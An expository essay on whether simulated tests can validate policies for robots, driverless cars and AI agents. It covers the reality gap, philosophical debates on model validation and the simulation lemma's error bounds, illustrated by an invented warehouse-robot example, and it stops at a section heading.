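# Can a Simulation Validate Rules of Conduct for Use in the Real World?

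## What testing a rule of conduct in simulation means

Testing a rule of conduct in simulation means running it inside a computer model of the world to learn how it would work in the real world. Engineers test the control programs of robots and driverless cars this way, traffic planners test signal timings, and software companies test AI agents. The usual technical term for such a rule is a *policy*, which specifies what to do in each situation. People may write a policy by hand, or a machine may learn it.

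A *simulator* is a computer model that takes each action a policy picks and predicts what would happen next. The policy then picks another action, and so on until the run ends. The policy's *simulated efficiency* is its average score over many such runs. A *real trial* runs the policy where it has to work, with real consequences.

This example and its figures are invented. A warehouse robot carries boxes from the shelves to the packing tables and shares the aisles with human workers. Its policy is to stop whenever a person comes within two metres of its path and wait until the path is clear. In the simulator, where the workers walk their own routes and ignore the robot, it makes 90 deliveries an hour. On the warehouse floor it makes 55, because the workers walk in front of it once they learn that it always stops.

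Anyone who relies on the figure of 90 needs two kinds of check. *Verification* means checking that the program computes the model its designers intended: that the simulated workers walk at the speed in the specification, say, or that a robot at rest stays at rest. *Validation* means checking that the model, or the policy under test in it, is good enough for a stated real use. The warehouse simulator could pass every verification test and still give the wrong answer, since its designers intended the workers to ignore the robot and the program makes them do so. Validity also depends on the purpose. The same simulator may be perfectly good for finding out whether the robot can turn at the end of each aisle, and no good for predicting deliveries. (Whether anyone can validate a model of an open world at all is a matter of dispute.)

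### Why people simulate

Trials on real robots are slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cited an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve a way of driving without collisions (100 rounds of selection at 39 minutes each). Real robots also break, and they need power, supervision and someone to put them back at the start. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, ran a similar task in a simulator. Each run simulated about eleven hours of driving, in a thousand evaluations of forty seconds, and took a workstation of the time about 40 minutes. Simulators now run thousands of robots at once, according to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

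Danger and rarity are stronger reasons to test in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a driverless car would have to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software may require new evidence, and road tests expose other road users to the failures the testers are looking for. In a simulator, testers can stage a rare or hazardous situation whenever they like.

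The warehouse designers can also replay the same near miss with a different policy and change nothing else, which they could never do exactly on a real warehouse floor. This advantage has limits, since some driving simulators give different results on repeated runs of the same test.

### What a simulated score might be evidence for

The 90 deliveries an hour could support several different claims about the robot, and the real figure of 55 does not refute them all.

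A *level claim* states what score a policy will achieve in reality. "The robot will make 90 deliveries an hour" is a level claim, and it is too high by 35. A warehouse that needs 900 deliveries an hour would order ten robots based on the simulation but need seventeen.

A *ranking claim* states only that one policy will do better than another. Suppose the designers also try a more cautious version that stops at five metres instead of two, and it scores 60 in the simulator and 35 on the floor. Both level claims fail, but the simulator still puts the two policies in the right order. Now suppose they try a policy that slows down and steers around people without stopping. It scores 80 in the simulator and 70 on the floor, because workers cannot count on it to stop and so keep out of its way. The two-metre rule scores higher than this policy in the simulator but lower on the floor. An error that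 lowers every score by about the same proportion does not change the order, but an error that mainly affects one policy can reverse it. Roboticists who compare simulated with real scores therefore look at the order of the policies as well as the size of the difference.

A *safety claim* states that serious failures will be rarer than some stated rate, for example that the robot will hit a person less than once in a million deliveries. The number of deliveries per hour is little evidence for such a claim. At 55 deliveries an hour, a single robot running day and night would need more than two years to make a million, which is a strong incentive to rely on the simulator instead. However, workers now step in front of the robot far more often than the simulated workers did. This habit reduces deliveries and also changes the danger, because the sensors and brakes have to work each time. A simulator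 that leaves it out tests them too rarely, and perhaps with people too far away.

Many tests end in a pass or a fail, and a simulated test can get either verdict wrong. Tests in a simulator that is more forgiving than reality may miss failures that occur in the real system, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call *false confidence*. They call a simulated failure that does not occur in reality a *false alarm*. If the warehouse had set a pass mark of 80 deliveries, the robot's 90 would be a case of false confidence. A false alarm might arise at a narrow doorway. Simulated workers who never step back would stand facing the motionless robot until the run timed out, and the designers might spend weeks fixing a deadlock that real workers avoid by moving aside.

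Real use tends to expose false confidence in a policy eventually, harming the people it affects. A false alarm may never be discovered, because people seldom try a policy in the real world after it has failed in simulation.

A more realistic simulation can still produce either error. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests and concluded that narrowing one discrepancy, or adding real-world content, does not by itself establish that simulated and real verdicts agree. That agreement has to be checked for the particular claim being made.

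### Where the gap comes from

The *reality gap*, also called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in a given policy's score. If J_sim(π) is the average score of a policy π in the simulator and J_real(π) its average score in reality, the performance gap is

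G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

and comes to 35 for the stopping robot. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. A simulator may have the colour of every shelf wrong at no cost to a robot that steers by sonar. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a perfect copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can still transfer if it is robust to the differences.

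Some of the gap arises because the simulator models the right mechanisms but uses the wrong values for mass, friction or delay. Friction is hard to model, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) notes that simulators often underestimate it, so motor commands that work in simulation are too weak to get the real robot moving.

Measurement can correct a wrong parameter value, but it cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a cable that twists as the robot moves. If the model leaves out the twisting, no choice of parameter values can correct it. Simulators also commonly leave out batteries, whose voltage drops under load and with age, so a real motor may lack the torque that a simulated motor always has.

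Simulated sensors can also differ from real ones. Depth cameras lose readings on shiny surfaces, and real sensor noise varies with light, temperature and motion, whereas many simulators add random noise with a fixed spread. The warehouse robot might miss a worker standing beside a pallet wrapped in glossy plastic film.

Another gap comes from how simulations model people. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulated humans usually follow predefined paths with a few basic reactions, and a learned policy can exploit this. The warehouse gap is of this kind. Better data on how the workers moved before the robot arrived would not have closed it, because their habit of walking in front of the robot developed in response to its policy.

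A simulator can represent each situation accurately but still include them in the wrong proportions. If the designers built their test runs from quiet mornings, the result holds for quiet mornings but may not hold for the December rush.

The score may also omit what matters. *Physical AI* describes a simulated robot that gets credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. A score based on deliveries per hour also leaves out the workers' time. On the real floor, the workers no longer wait for the robot, and if they pack more boxes as a result, the drop from 90 to 55 overstates the loss.

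Outside robotics, *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) similarly sorts the gaps between simulation and reality for AI agents that run on large general-purpose models. It separates gaps in what the agent observes, what it can do, what happens after it acts, and how it is rewarded.

A single score is not enough to identify which of these sources is responsible. *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses. The warehouse designers could do this at night on an empty floor. If the robot moved as the simulator predicted, they could largely rule out friction and motors and turn to the simulated workers. If they then adjusted those workers until the simulator also gave 55, the agreement would prove little, because they had forced it. Engineers cannot show that a simulator is accurate with the data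 they used to fit it, or certify a policy with the trials they used to choose it. The designers would need a fresh test, perhaps with a policy they had not used in the adjustment.

### From evolved robots to Doyle's catch

The idea of a reality gap took shape in the 1990s in evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolve robot controllers over many generations by keeping and varying the ones that score best. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

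Jakobi and colleagues tested that pessimism in 1995 on the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot and evolved small neural networks in it under three conditions: no sensor or motor noise, noise at the level they had measured, and double that level. Then they loaded the networks onto the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

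| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Steering towards a lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were the researchers' own judgements and each average covers only five runs, so the ordering is suggestive at best. The individual failures are more instructive. One controller, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the network was blind on one side, it ended up hitting things. Another controller had evolved to depend on the doubled noise, which occasionally pushed its sensor readings high enough to drive it forward. In front of the real lamp, it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

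Jakobi went on to argue that no simulation can copy the world perfectly, because it models only some features, and those inaccurately. Jakobi therefore modelled only the few interactions the task needed and varied everything else at random between trials, so that a controller could score reliably only by ignoring what varied. In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, register which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and no proper model of the junction, yet the evolved controllers worked robustly on the real robot. Jakobi counted a controller as having crossed the reality gap if it did its task reliably in reality, whether or not its behaviour there matched the simulation. By that standard, a policy can succeed even if the level claim made for it fails.

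Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, objected that Jakobi had given no general method for deciding what to randomise, or how. They tested a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. Over ten runs, the best gaits an optimiser found in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds, but the same gaits covered an average of only 411 millimetres on the real robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet badly, and an optimiser selects gaits by their simulated score, even when a badly modelled effect raises that score.

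They then tried 5,500 gaits in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot and drew a map of each. The simulated map had four peaks and the real one apparently had a single important peak, but gaits in one region did well on both. Their method, which Koos and colleagues had introduced in 2012, uses about ten real trials to learn where the simulator and reality agree, and favours gaits from there. The gaits it found performed about equally well in both settings and beat those from every other method in the comparison on the real robot, though they were not the best possible in simulation or on the robot.

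Alderson and Doyle (2010) had by then given a more general form of this warning, one not limited to small laboratory machines. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, they wrote that simulation and rapid prototyping tools had become so powerful that it was "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They explained that making a system work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when conditions vary. They define a property of a system as robust to a set of disturbances if it stays the same under them. One system can be robust to some disturbances and fragile to others, so calling it robust without naming the property and the disturbances tells readers very little.

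Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight. It carried a backup flight computer in case the main one failed, but a software fault crashed the backup and, moments later, the main one. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and served no purpose in that phase of the flight. In the warehouse, the designers had allowed for workers who cross the robot's path, and the delivery rate held up well against them, but the designers had not considered workers who know that the robot will stop. The safety researcher David Woods discussed this problem in 2016 as *Doyle's catch*, which is that the real world is far from idealised and a system needs enough robustness to close the gap between the demonstration and real use.

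## Whether a model of the world can be validated at all

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), published in *Science*, argues that no check of a model against the world can establish what people want from it. This challenges designers who hope to escape Doyle's catch by checking a simulator against the world before trusting it. The paper discusses computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments were using to justify policy. One case was Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a store for high-level nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy's assessment of the site defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

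### The argument of 1994

Oreskes and colleagues use *verification* to mean demonstrating that a model is true, which is far more than checking that the program computes what its designers intended. They accept that people can prove things about an algorithm, because its symbols mean whatever the programmer defines them to mean. An algorithm is a closed system, in which nothing outside the definitions can affect the result, whereas models of nature are open.

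They illustrate openness with a promise to stay at home and revise the paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home because there has been a death in the author's family. The promise looks false to the visitor, but it was an honest statement of intent that didn't allow for such an event. Groundwater models are also incomplete. A modeller needs the porosity of blocks of rock that may be kilometres across, but usually measures it on a much smaller scale. Drilling enough holes to measure every block could change how water moves through the rock.

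Modellers fill such gaps with assumptions, which complicate every test. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of the assumptions. A successful prediction is in one respect even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. For example, a simulation might produce the right number of deliveries because its robot is too slow and its workers are too considerate.

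Suppose an author always stays home to revise a paper when it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home revising can't conclude that it is raining, because the author may also do this on a fine afternoon. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is the same mistake, which logicians call *affirming the consequent*. Successful predictions can confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and a large and varied set of them does so more strongly, but they never prove that the model is true.

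A model that has matched the data so far may still predict the future badly. Modellers often hold back part of their data to test a model, but according to Oreskes and colleagues the model usually does badly on the test, and the modellers then adjust it to fit the held-back data as well. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five "post-audits", in which hydrologists compared earlier forecasts with what happened. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately. Such forecasts typically fail because the modellers misconceived the system or did not anticipate a change in it. In several cases they had fitted the model to records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

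Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, applied the argument to models of lead in the environment. Scientists do not fully understand how the body processes lead, and they can hardly measure how much a particular child swallows. They simplify, for instance by using measurements taken at one time to represent years of exposure, and they assume that the system will stay stable. Oreskes concluded that nobody can demonstrate the predictive reliability of such a model before using it, and proposed the word *evaluation*, which does not imply that the model will pass. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and still fitted the observations, and Oreskes remarks that users of a computerised version would have had every right to call it validated. The US National Research Council adopted the new word in *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007),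 noting that some of the older terms suggest a one-time approval.

Oreskes and colleagues say that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind, so their logical argument gives no more reason to distrust a groundwater forecast than a tide table. The post-audits do give a reason, though there are only five of them. In a later chapter in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes draws a more useful distinction. She argues that successful prediction has generally come in short, repetitive systems with few measurable variables, and even there only after scientists had learned from failed predictions. A robot crossing the same floor hundreds of times a day comes fairly close to that description, at least until people react to it, but a nuclear waste store does not.

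The chapter also describes a *complexity paradox*. Each process that modellers add makes a model more realistic, but it also adds quantities to estimate and makes tests of the whole model harder to interpret. If the warehouse designers gave their simulated workers fatigue, hurry and bad moods, they would have to estimate numbers for all of these, and the simulator's predictions might become less certain even though it looked more convincing.

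### Validation for a purpose

Many engineers validate a simulator for its intended use, without claiming to have shown that it is true. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) describes how they test it over a stated domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work. The developers first decide which outputs matter and how much error they can accept, preferably before they build the model. They then compare the model with the real system under various sets of conditions. In the warehouse, they might require the simulated delivery rate to be within five deliveries an hour of the real one, with ten to twenty workers on the floor.

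Sargent notes that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that success under many sets does not guarantee success under the rest. Testing a model over its whole domain usually costs too much, so developers stop when they have enough confidence in it. Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the *model builder's risk* and the chance of accepting an invalid one the *model user's risk*, and insists on keeping the user's risk small.

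The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should test whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, since it idealises and leaves things out, so trying to confirm it as a whole is misguided and can lead people to trust results that the test didn't cover. Parker distinguishes two senses of adequacy. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances. A model of storm surges might be adequate for trained forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in today's climate, and inadequate for other people or in another climate.

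Evaluators can test a model's adequacy directly by trying it in a sample of the relevant uses. How much support this gives depends on the sample's size and whether it is random or happens to contain easy cases. Often they can only test the model indirectly, in other situations, and must then judge how much the differences matter. Parker gives the example of a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of the century. A direct test was impossible because at most one of the climate scenarios will happen. The team compared the model with past observations and with more complex models, and checked whether experts and stakeholders found its responses plausible, such as the fall in flood damage after a change to the dikes. Parker notes that they did not explain why passing these tests together was sufficient.

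Oreskes and colleagues had already answered this defence in their notes. Even when the claim is restricted to one site and one range of conditions, several models can still fit the same data. Somebody also has to decide what accuracy is acceptable. Showing that a model is adequate for demonstrating a waste site's compliance with the regulations does not establish that the regulations themselves are adequate.

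The two sides also treat cancelling errors differently. Oreskes and colleagues see them as a danger because they make a faulty model look correct. Parker allows that a model may be adequate because its errors systematically compensate for one another. Both can be right, depending on whether the errors still cancel in the model's intended use.

Parker also replies to the worry that evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate. The reply is that the evidence sometimes doesn't settle the question, and evaluators can then look for a less demanding purpose. Climate models may be inadequate for predicting change within a given margin but still adequate for showing what could happen. Similarly, the warehouse designers could give up the specific figure of 90 deliveries and defend only a ranking of two policies, or use the simulator only to look for ways a policy might fail.

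The engineers have the better case about what validation means, because nobody needs a true model of a warehouse to choose between two robots. The objection about standards is harder to dismiss, since the robot's maker, the warehouse manager and the workers might each accept a different amount of error.

### When the policy changes the conditions

Suppose the warehouse designers follow Sargent's procedure. They film the workers for a month before the robot arrives, and the simulator reproduces their movements within the agreed error at every level of staffing. Then the robot arrives, and the workers learn that it always stops for them.

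This case doesn't refute the principle of validation for a purpose, because nobody had validated the simulator for workers with that habit. But the principle would not have warned the designers. They had defined the valid range by the quantities they had thought of, such as the number of workers and the width of the aisles, and all of these are still within their limits. The simulator has no variable for the habit that changed. Sargent makes a similar concession that when people design a new system or a modification to an old one, their theories of how it will behave remain proposals, because there is nothing yet to test them on. A new policy is often a modification of this kind.

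The reply survives if the policy itself counts as one of the conditions. The designers would then claim only that the simulator is accurate for the two-metre rule, say, and would need fresh grounds for using it on the rule that steers around people. If the slow simulated robot and the considerate simulated workers happened to cancel under the first rule, they might not do so under the second, which depends more on speed. (Researchers testing inventory rules have likewise found that a simulator's fidelity depends on the policy.)

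How much new evidence a policy needs depends on what it changes. If a robot's stopping distance moves from 2 metres to 2.1, earlier tests still count for a lot, because workers have no obvious new reason to behave differently. Earlier tests count for less if the robot no longer stops, since workers then have a very good reason to change their behaviour. Mathematical bounds can be used to calculate a limit on the error in a policy's score, but only if the size of the model's error under that policy is already known or assumed.

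### Argument or experiment

This problem rests on a philosophical dispute about what kind of evidence a simulated run provides. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, recognise only two sources of knowledge about the world: discovery, in which people observe the world, often after intervening in it, and inference, which transforms knowledge they already have. They argue that simulation is inference. A physicist can work out the swing of a pendulum on paper or have a computer calculate it in small steps. Both results follow from the same equation, and a patient enough person could check every step the computer took.

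Monte Carlo simulations use random numbers that nobody can predict, but their results still follow from the formulas they are given. Beisbart and Norton estimated π/4 (about 0.7854) by averaging a formula over random numbers. In one series they got 0.8163 with a hundred numbers and 0.7851 with ten thousand. The random numbers only selected which calculations to make. In their view, a simulation can provide knowledge of the outside world only if somebody has put such knowledge into it, although the conclusion may be new to everyone. The robot's 90 deliveries an hour are then the conclusion of a very long argument, and one of its premises is that workers ignore the robot. A million more runs would make the average more precise but would not change that premise.

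Other philosophers see simulation as closer to experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), Eric Winsberg stresses that simulators rely on techniques that neither theory nor mathematics dictates, so it takes expertise to establish that their results are reliable. Parker, in earlier work, emphasised that a simulation runs on a physical machine, which on the encyclopedia's reading puts it on a par with ordinary experiment as a source of knowledge. Margaret Morrison holds that many simulations are experiments because they use models in the same way that experiments do. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* takes a position in between, accepting that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments but denying that people gain knowledge from them as they do from arguments. It calls them "surrogate experiments".

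In *Experiments versus models* (2005), the economist Mary Morgan compares mathematical models with laboratory experiments on people. She grants that a model can surprise its builder, but the builder can still trace the surprise back to what went into the model. An experiment can also *confound*, by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain. Economists found, for example, that people may choose one bet over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. They first tried to eliminate such patterns as artefacts of the experimental design, then accepted them as real behaviour when the patterns persisted through many replications and variations. Morgan argues that an experiment can confound only if its participants are free to do something the experimenter did not expect.

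The warehouse simulator could easily surprise its designers, perhaps by showing that a second robot blocks the aisles and lowers the delivery rate, but they could trace that result to the simulated aisles and speeds. The real workers confounded them by stepping in front of a robot on purpose, which nothing in the simulator would have produced.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, doubt that any of this is peculiar to simulation. Scientists often study one system to learn about another: they give mice a substance to learn about human cancer, and put a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel to learn about an aeroplane. In each case they establish a result about the stand-in and then have to justify applying it to the real target. Frigg and Reiss are right that this second step is an old problem. It is also the step that matters for a policy, and calling the simulated run an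 experiment does nothing to justify taking it. Morgan's point concerns the stand-in itself, because a simulator built entirely from its designers' assumptions, unlike a mouse or a wind tunnel, cannot behave in ways that nobody wrote into it.

### What only contact with the world can supply

Developers can take many of a simulator's parameters from existing records, such as the weights of boxes and the walking speeds of workers, without running a new trial. Records can also show how often each situation arises. From a year of order logs, the designers could have learned how much busier December is than a quiet morning in spring, and chosen their mix of test runs to match. Sargent describes a more direct method, *trace-driven simulation*, in which developers feed recorded inputs into the model instead of drawing them from an assumed distribution.

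Replaying the workers' filmed paths would not have corrected the warehouse simulator, because the filmed workers could not react to a robot that was not there. The need for a new trial is therefore clearest when designers want to know how people will respond to an untried policy. Records from another warehouse with a similar robot would help as an indirect test, in Parker's sense, but without them designers have to guess. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a survey of large-scale energy modelling, describes how hard it is to learn human responses even from the past. Modellers can compare a model's results for past years with what happened, but to reproduce people's decisions they would need to know exactly what information each person had at the time.

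Mechanisms that nobody modelled are a less clear-cut case. If a mechanism was already at work during data collection, it may cause a persistent mismatch between model and data, and a careful analyst may find it without a trial. But if the new policy triggers the mechanism, earlier data will not show it. For example, a robot that brakes hundreds of times a day might wear a groove in the floor at the end of each aisle, which films of people walking would never show.

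Finding effects that the score leaves out requires a real trial and someone who looks for them. A trial that logged only deliveries per hour would not have recorded the time the workers saved, and neither did the simulator. To find it, the designers would have had to watch the packing tables or ask the packers.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a general reason why some of this knowledge can't be had in advance. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) describes market competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Hayek argues that economists who start by assuming all the relevant facts are known remove the reason for having competition, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. One could test the theory of competition in an artificial situation where the observer knows all the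 facts in advance, but the result would be of little interest.

Much of the knowledge Hayek has in mind is an ability to notice opportunities. People could not write it down for a planner, and they can use it effectively only once they learn from prices what others want and how urgently. A questionnaire given to the workers before the robot arrived might have had the same problem. They could hardly have reported a habit they did not yet have, and they discovered that stepping out was worthwhile only when they met a machine that stopped.

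Hayek argues that because nobody knows beforehand what competition should find, nobody can measure how much of it competition has found. He says we can only compare societies that use competition with societies that do not, and he thinks the historical evidence strongly supports competition. That is a very broad comparison to rest a theory on. Designers testing a policy are better placed, since they can compare the 55 real deliveries with the 90 simulated ones. But they still cannot tell from that trial how a rule they never tried would have done.

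### How far a real trial reaches

A real trial is direct evidence only about its own place and time. Frigg and Reiss count clinical trials as stand-ins, because doctors use results from a small group of patients to draw conclusions about everyone else. In Parker's terms, one good month in one warehouse shows that the policy worked in that instance. To show that it works for a type of use, the designers would need a sample of warehouses, preferably including some that did not volunteer.

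The trial may also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Morgan warns that laboratory experiments risk "over-tamed behaviour", in which the set-up constrains people so much that the results may not apply to ordinary life. If a safety officer walks beside the robot during its first month, the workers may keep out of its way and take up their habit only when the officer leaves. The designers also cannot return the floor to its starting state, as they can with the simulator. If they try the two-metre rule in March and the steering robot in April, the workers will already have learned to expect a robot that stops, so the comparison depends on which was tried first.

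Validation can also miss rare failures. At 55 deliveries an hour, one robot working around the clock makes about 40,000 deliveries in a month. Suppose it injured someone once in every 100,000 deliveries on average, ten times the designers' limit of one in a million. About two months in three would pass without an injury.

A trial's findings can also go out of date. Hayek observes that the usefulness of what competition discovers is largely temporary, whereas science looks for regularities that last. The figure of 55 deliveries depends on who works in the warehouse and what they have learned so far, but the reason for it may hold for longer. If the designers find that people step in front of the robot because they have learned that it stops, they can expect a second site with many temporary workers to start nearer to 90 deliveries and slow down as the staff get used to the robot. They would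 have to run a trial there to check.

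## How errors in the model become errors about the rule

A new trial at every site is expensive, so designers want to calculate in advance how much a simulator's errors could distort a policy's score. A theorem from computer science, the *simulation lemma*, turns a limit on the simulator's error at each step into a limit on the error in the score.

In the lemma, both the simulator and the real world are *Markov decision processes*. At each step, the world is in some *state* and the policy picks an *action*. The action earns a *reward*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy's *value* is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting has the same effect on the expected total as a 1 − γ chance that the run ends after each step.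 If γ is 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average, so if each step earns at most 1, a policy's value is at most 100.

In the warehouse, the state would include the positions of the robot, the boxes and the workers. The robot might earn 1 for each step that moves a box closer to the packing tables and 0 for each step it stands still. The state also has to include anything else that affects what happens next, such as what the workers have learned about the robot.

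### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the lemma in 2002, in a paper on how a learning machine should explore. It concerns a single policy running in two processes with the same states and actions but different rewards and probabilities. The difference in rewards is measured by ε_R, the largest error in the expected reward at any state. The difference in probabilities is measured by ε_T, the largest total error in the next-state probabilities from any state, where the total is the sum of the sizes of the errors. This sum counts each mistake twice, because if the simulator gives one state too much probability, it must give another too little. An ε_T of 0.02 therefore means that the simulator assigns up to one per cent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step.

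If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the performance gap G(π) between a policy's simulated and real values satisfies

G(π) ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

An error in the reward can recur at every step, and a run lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives the first term. An error in the probabilities is worse because one wrong transition can lose all the remaining reward, which may be as much as 1/(1 − γ). That transition can happen at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the second term contains the square of 1/(1 − γ). Doubling the length of a run doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second.

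With γ = 0.99, perfect rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the formula allows an error of 99 in a value that cannot exceed 100. With ε_T = 0.04 it allows 198, which is larger than any possible error and so gives the designers no information. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the way the usual proof adds up errors. When ε_T = 0.02, the proof assumes that the simulator can misplace another one per cent of the probability at every step, regardless of how much it has already misplaced. After 200 steps the total would be 200 per cent, although the simulator cannot misplace more than 100 per cent.

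Lobel and Parr instead kept track of the share of the probability on which the two processes still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε_T/2 of that share, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. If one per cent goes wrong per step, 37 per cent remains after 100 steps. On the remaining share the two processes differ by at most ε_R per step, and elsewhere they can differ by the whole reward of 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

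G(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With the same numbers as before, the limit is about 49.7 instead of 99.

Nobody can lower this limit without further assumptions, because a very simple example reaches it. In this example, a process has a good state that earns 1 at every step and a bad state that earns 0, and the world stays forever in whichever state it starts in. A second process is identical except that the world has a one per cent chance at each step of falling from the good state into the bad one. A run that starts in the good state is worth 100 in the first process and about 50.3 in the second. The first could be a simulator in which the robot never breaks down, and the second a real warehouse in which it can jam for good. An error of one per cent per step can therefore make the real value about half the simulated one.

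Lobel and Parr also give limits for runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With perfect rewards and ε_T = 0.02, they work out as follows:

| Steps in the run | Highest possible score | Older limit on the error | Tight limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The same simulator is accurate to within about 4 per cent over ten steps and almost useless as a guarantee over a thousand. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for this reason, some developers who train policies in learned models run the models for fewer than ten steps at a time. Short runs keep the error down, but they cannot show any consequence that takes longer to appear. The warehouse workers, for instance, took more than ten steps to learn that the robot stops.

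### What the limits leave out

Both formulas describe the worst case, and most simulators do better. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related limit for worlds in which small differences between states have only small effects. It compared the limit with the real gap in value for 525 combinations of a world, a policy and a faulty model. The limit held every time, and in the median case it was about 65 times the real gap. But on each of the two sets of test problems, the gap came within about 0.1 per cent of the limit at least once. Dividing the limit by 65 would have underestimated the gap in about half of the combinations.

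Designers also rarely know ε_T, because it is the largest error over every state and action, including those that nobody has recorded. Luo and colleagues note that this is hard to assess in practice, and they give a second version of the lemma that averages the model's error over the situations in the data, which developers can estimate. But this version adds a term for how much the policy under test differs from the policy that produced the data. That term is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took in the same state. If the warehouse designers had data only from the two-metre rule, which always stops, this version would give them no limit for the policy that steers around people.

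The infinite term reflects a real lack of evidence. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shop that sells out of its usual order and so can't tell whether a larger order would also have sold. The paper considers a simulator that matched the world when its developers fitted it, after which the world changed. If the change affects only an action that the current policy never takes, the policy's own data contain no trace of it. Refitting the simulator to those data every week doesn't help, and the loss compared with the best fixed policy grows with the square of the time the system runs.

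A further problem arises if the state leaves out something that matters. Parikh and colleagues study a simulator that predicts from what it records, while the real outcome also depends on a hidden quantity, such as demand. The warehouse workers' knowledge of the robot is also hidden. Workers in a given spot may stay there in their first week but step out in their fourth. A single set of transition probabilities for that spot can't describe both weeks, so the designers would need either a separate error for each week or a larger state.

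A limit on each policy's error is usually too weak to support a ranking claim. If two simulated values could each be wrong by 49.7, one policy would need a lead of more than 99.5 to be certain of winning in reality, and no value can exceed 100. Simulated rankings are often still correct, because errors that the policies share largely cancel out. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on individual scores from its accuracy on the differences between them, and recommends that evaluators report the differences. The designers would still have to find out how much of the error the policies share, which they can't work out from either version of the lemma.

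A safety claim requires much smaller errors. Suppose one delivery takes 100 steps and the designers want fewer than one collision in a million deliveries. If the simulator omits a collision risk of one in a hundred million per step, that omission alone adds about one collision per million deliveries, which is enough to miss the target. Engineers might hope to get friction right to within one per cent, but hardly anyone could measure how people move to one part in a hundred million. For safety, the lemma is therefore most useful as a warning that a collision-free record in simulation proves very little.

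### Why the winner looks too good

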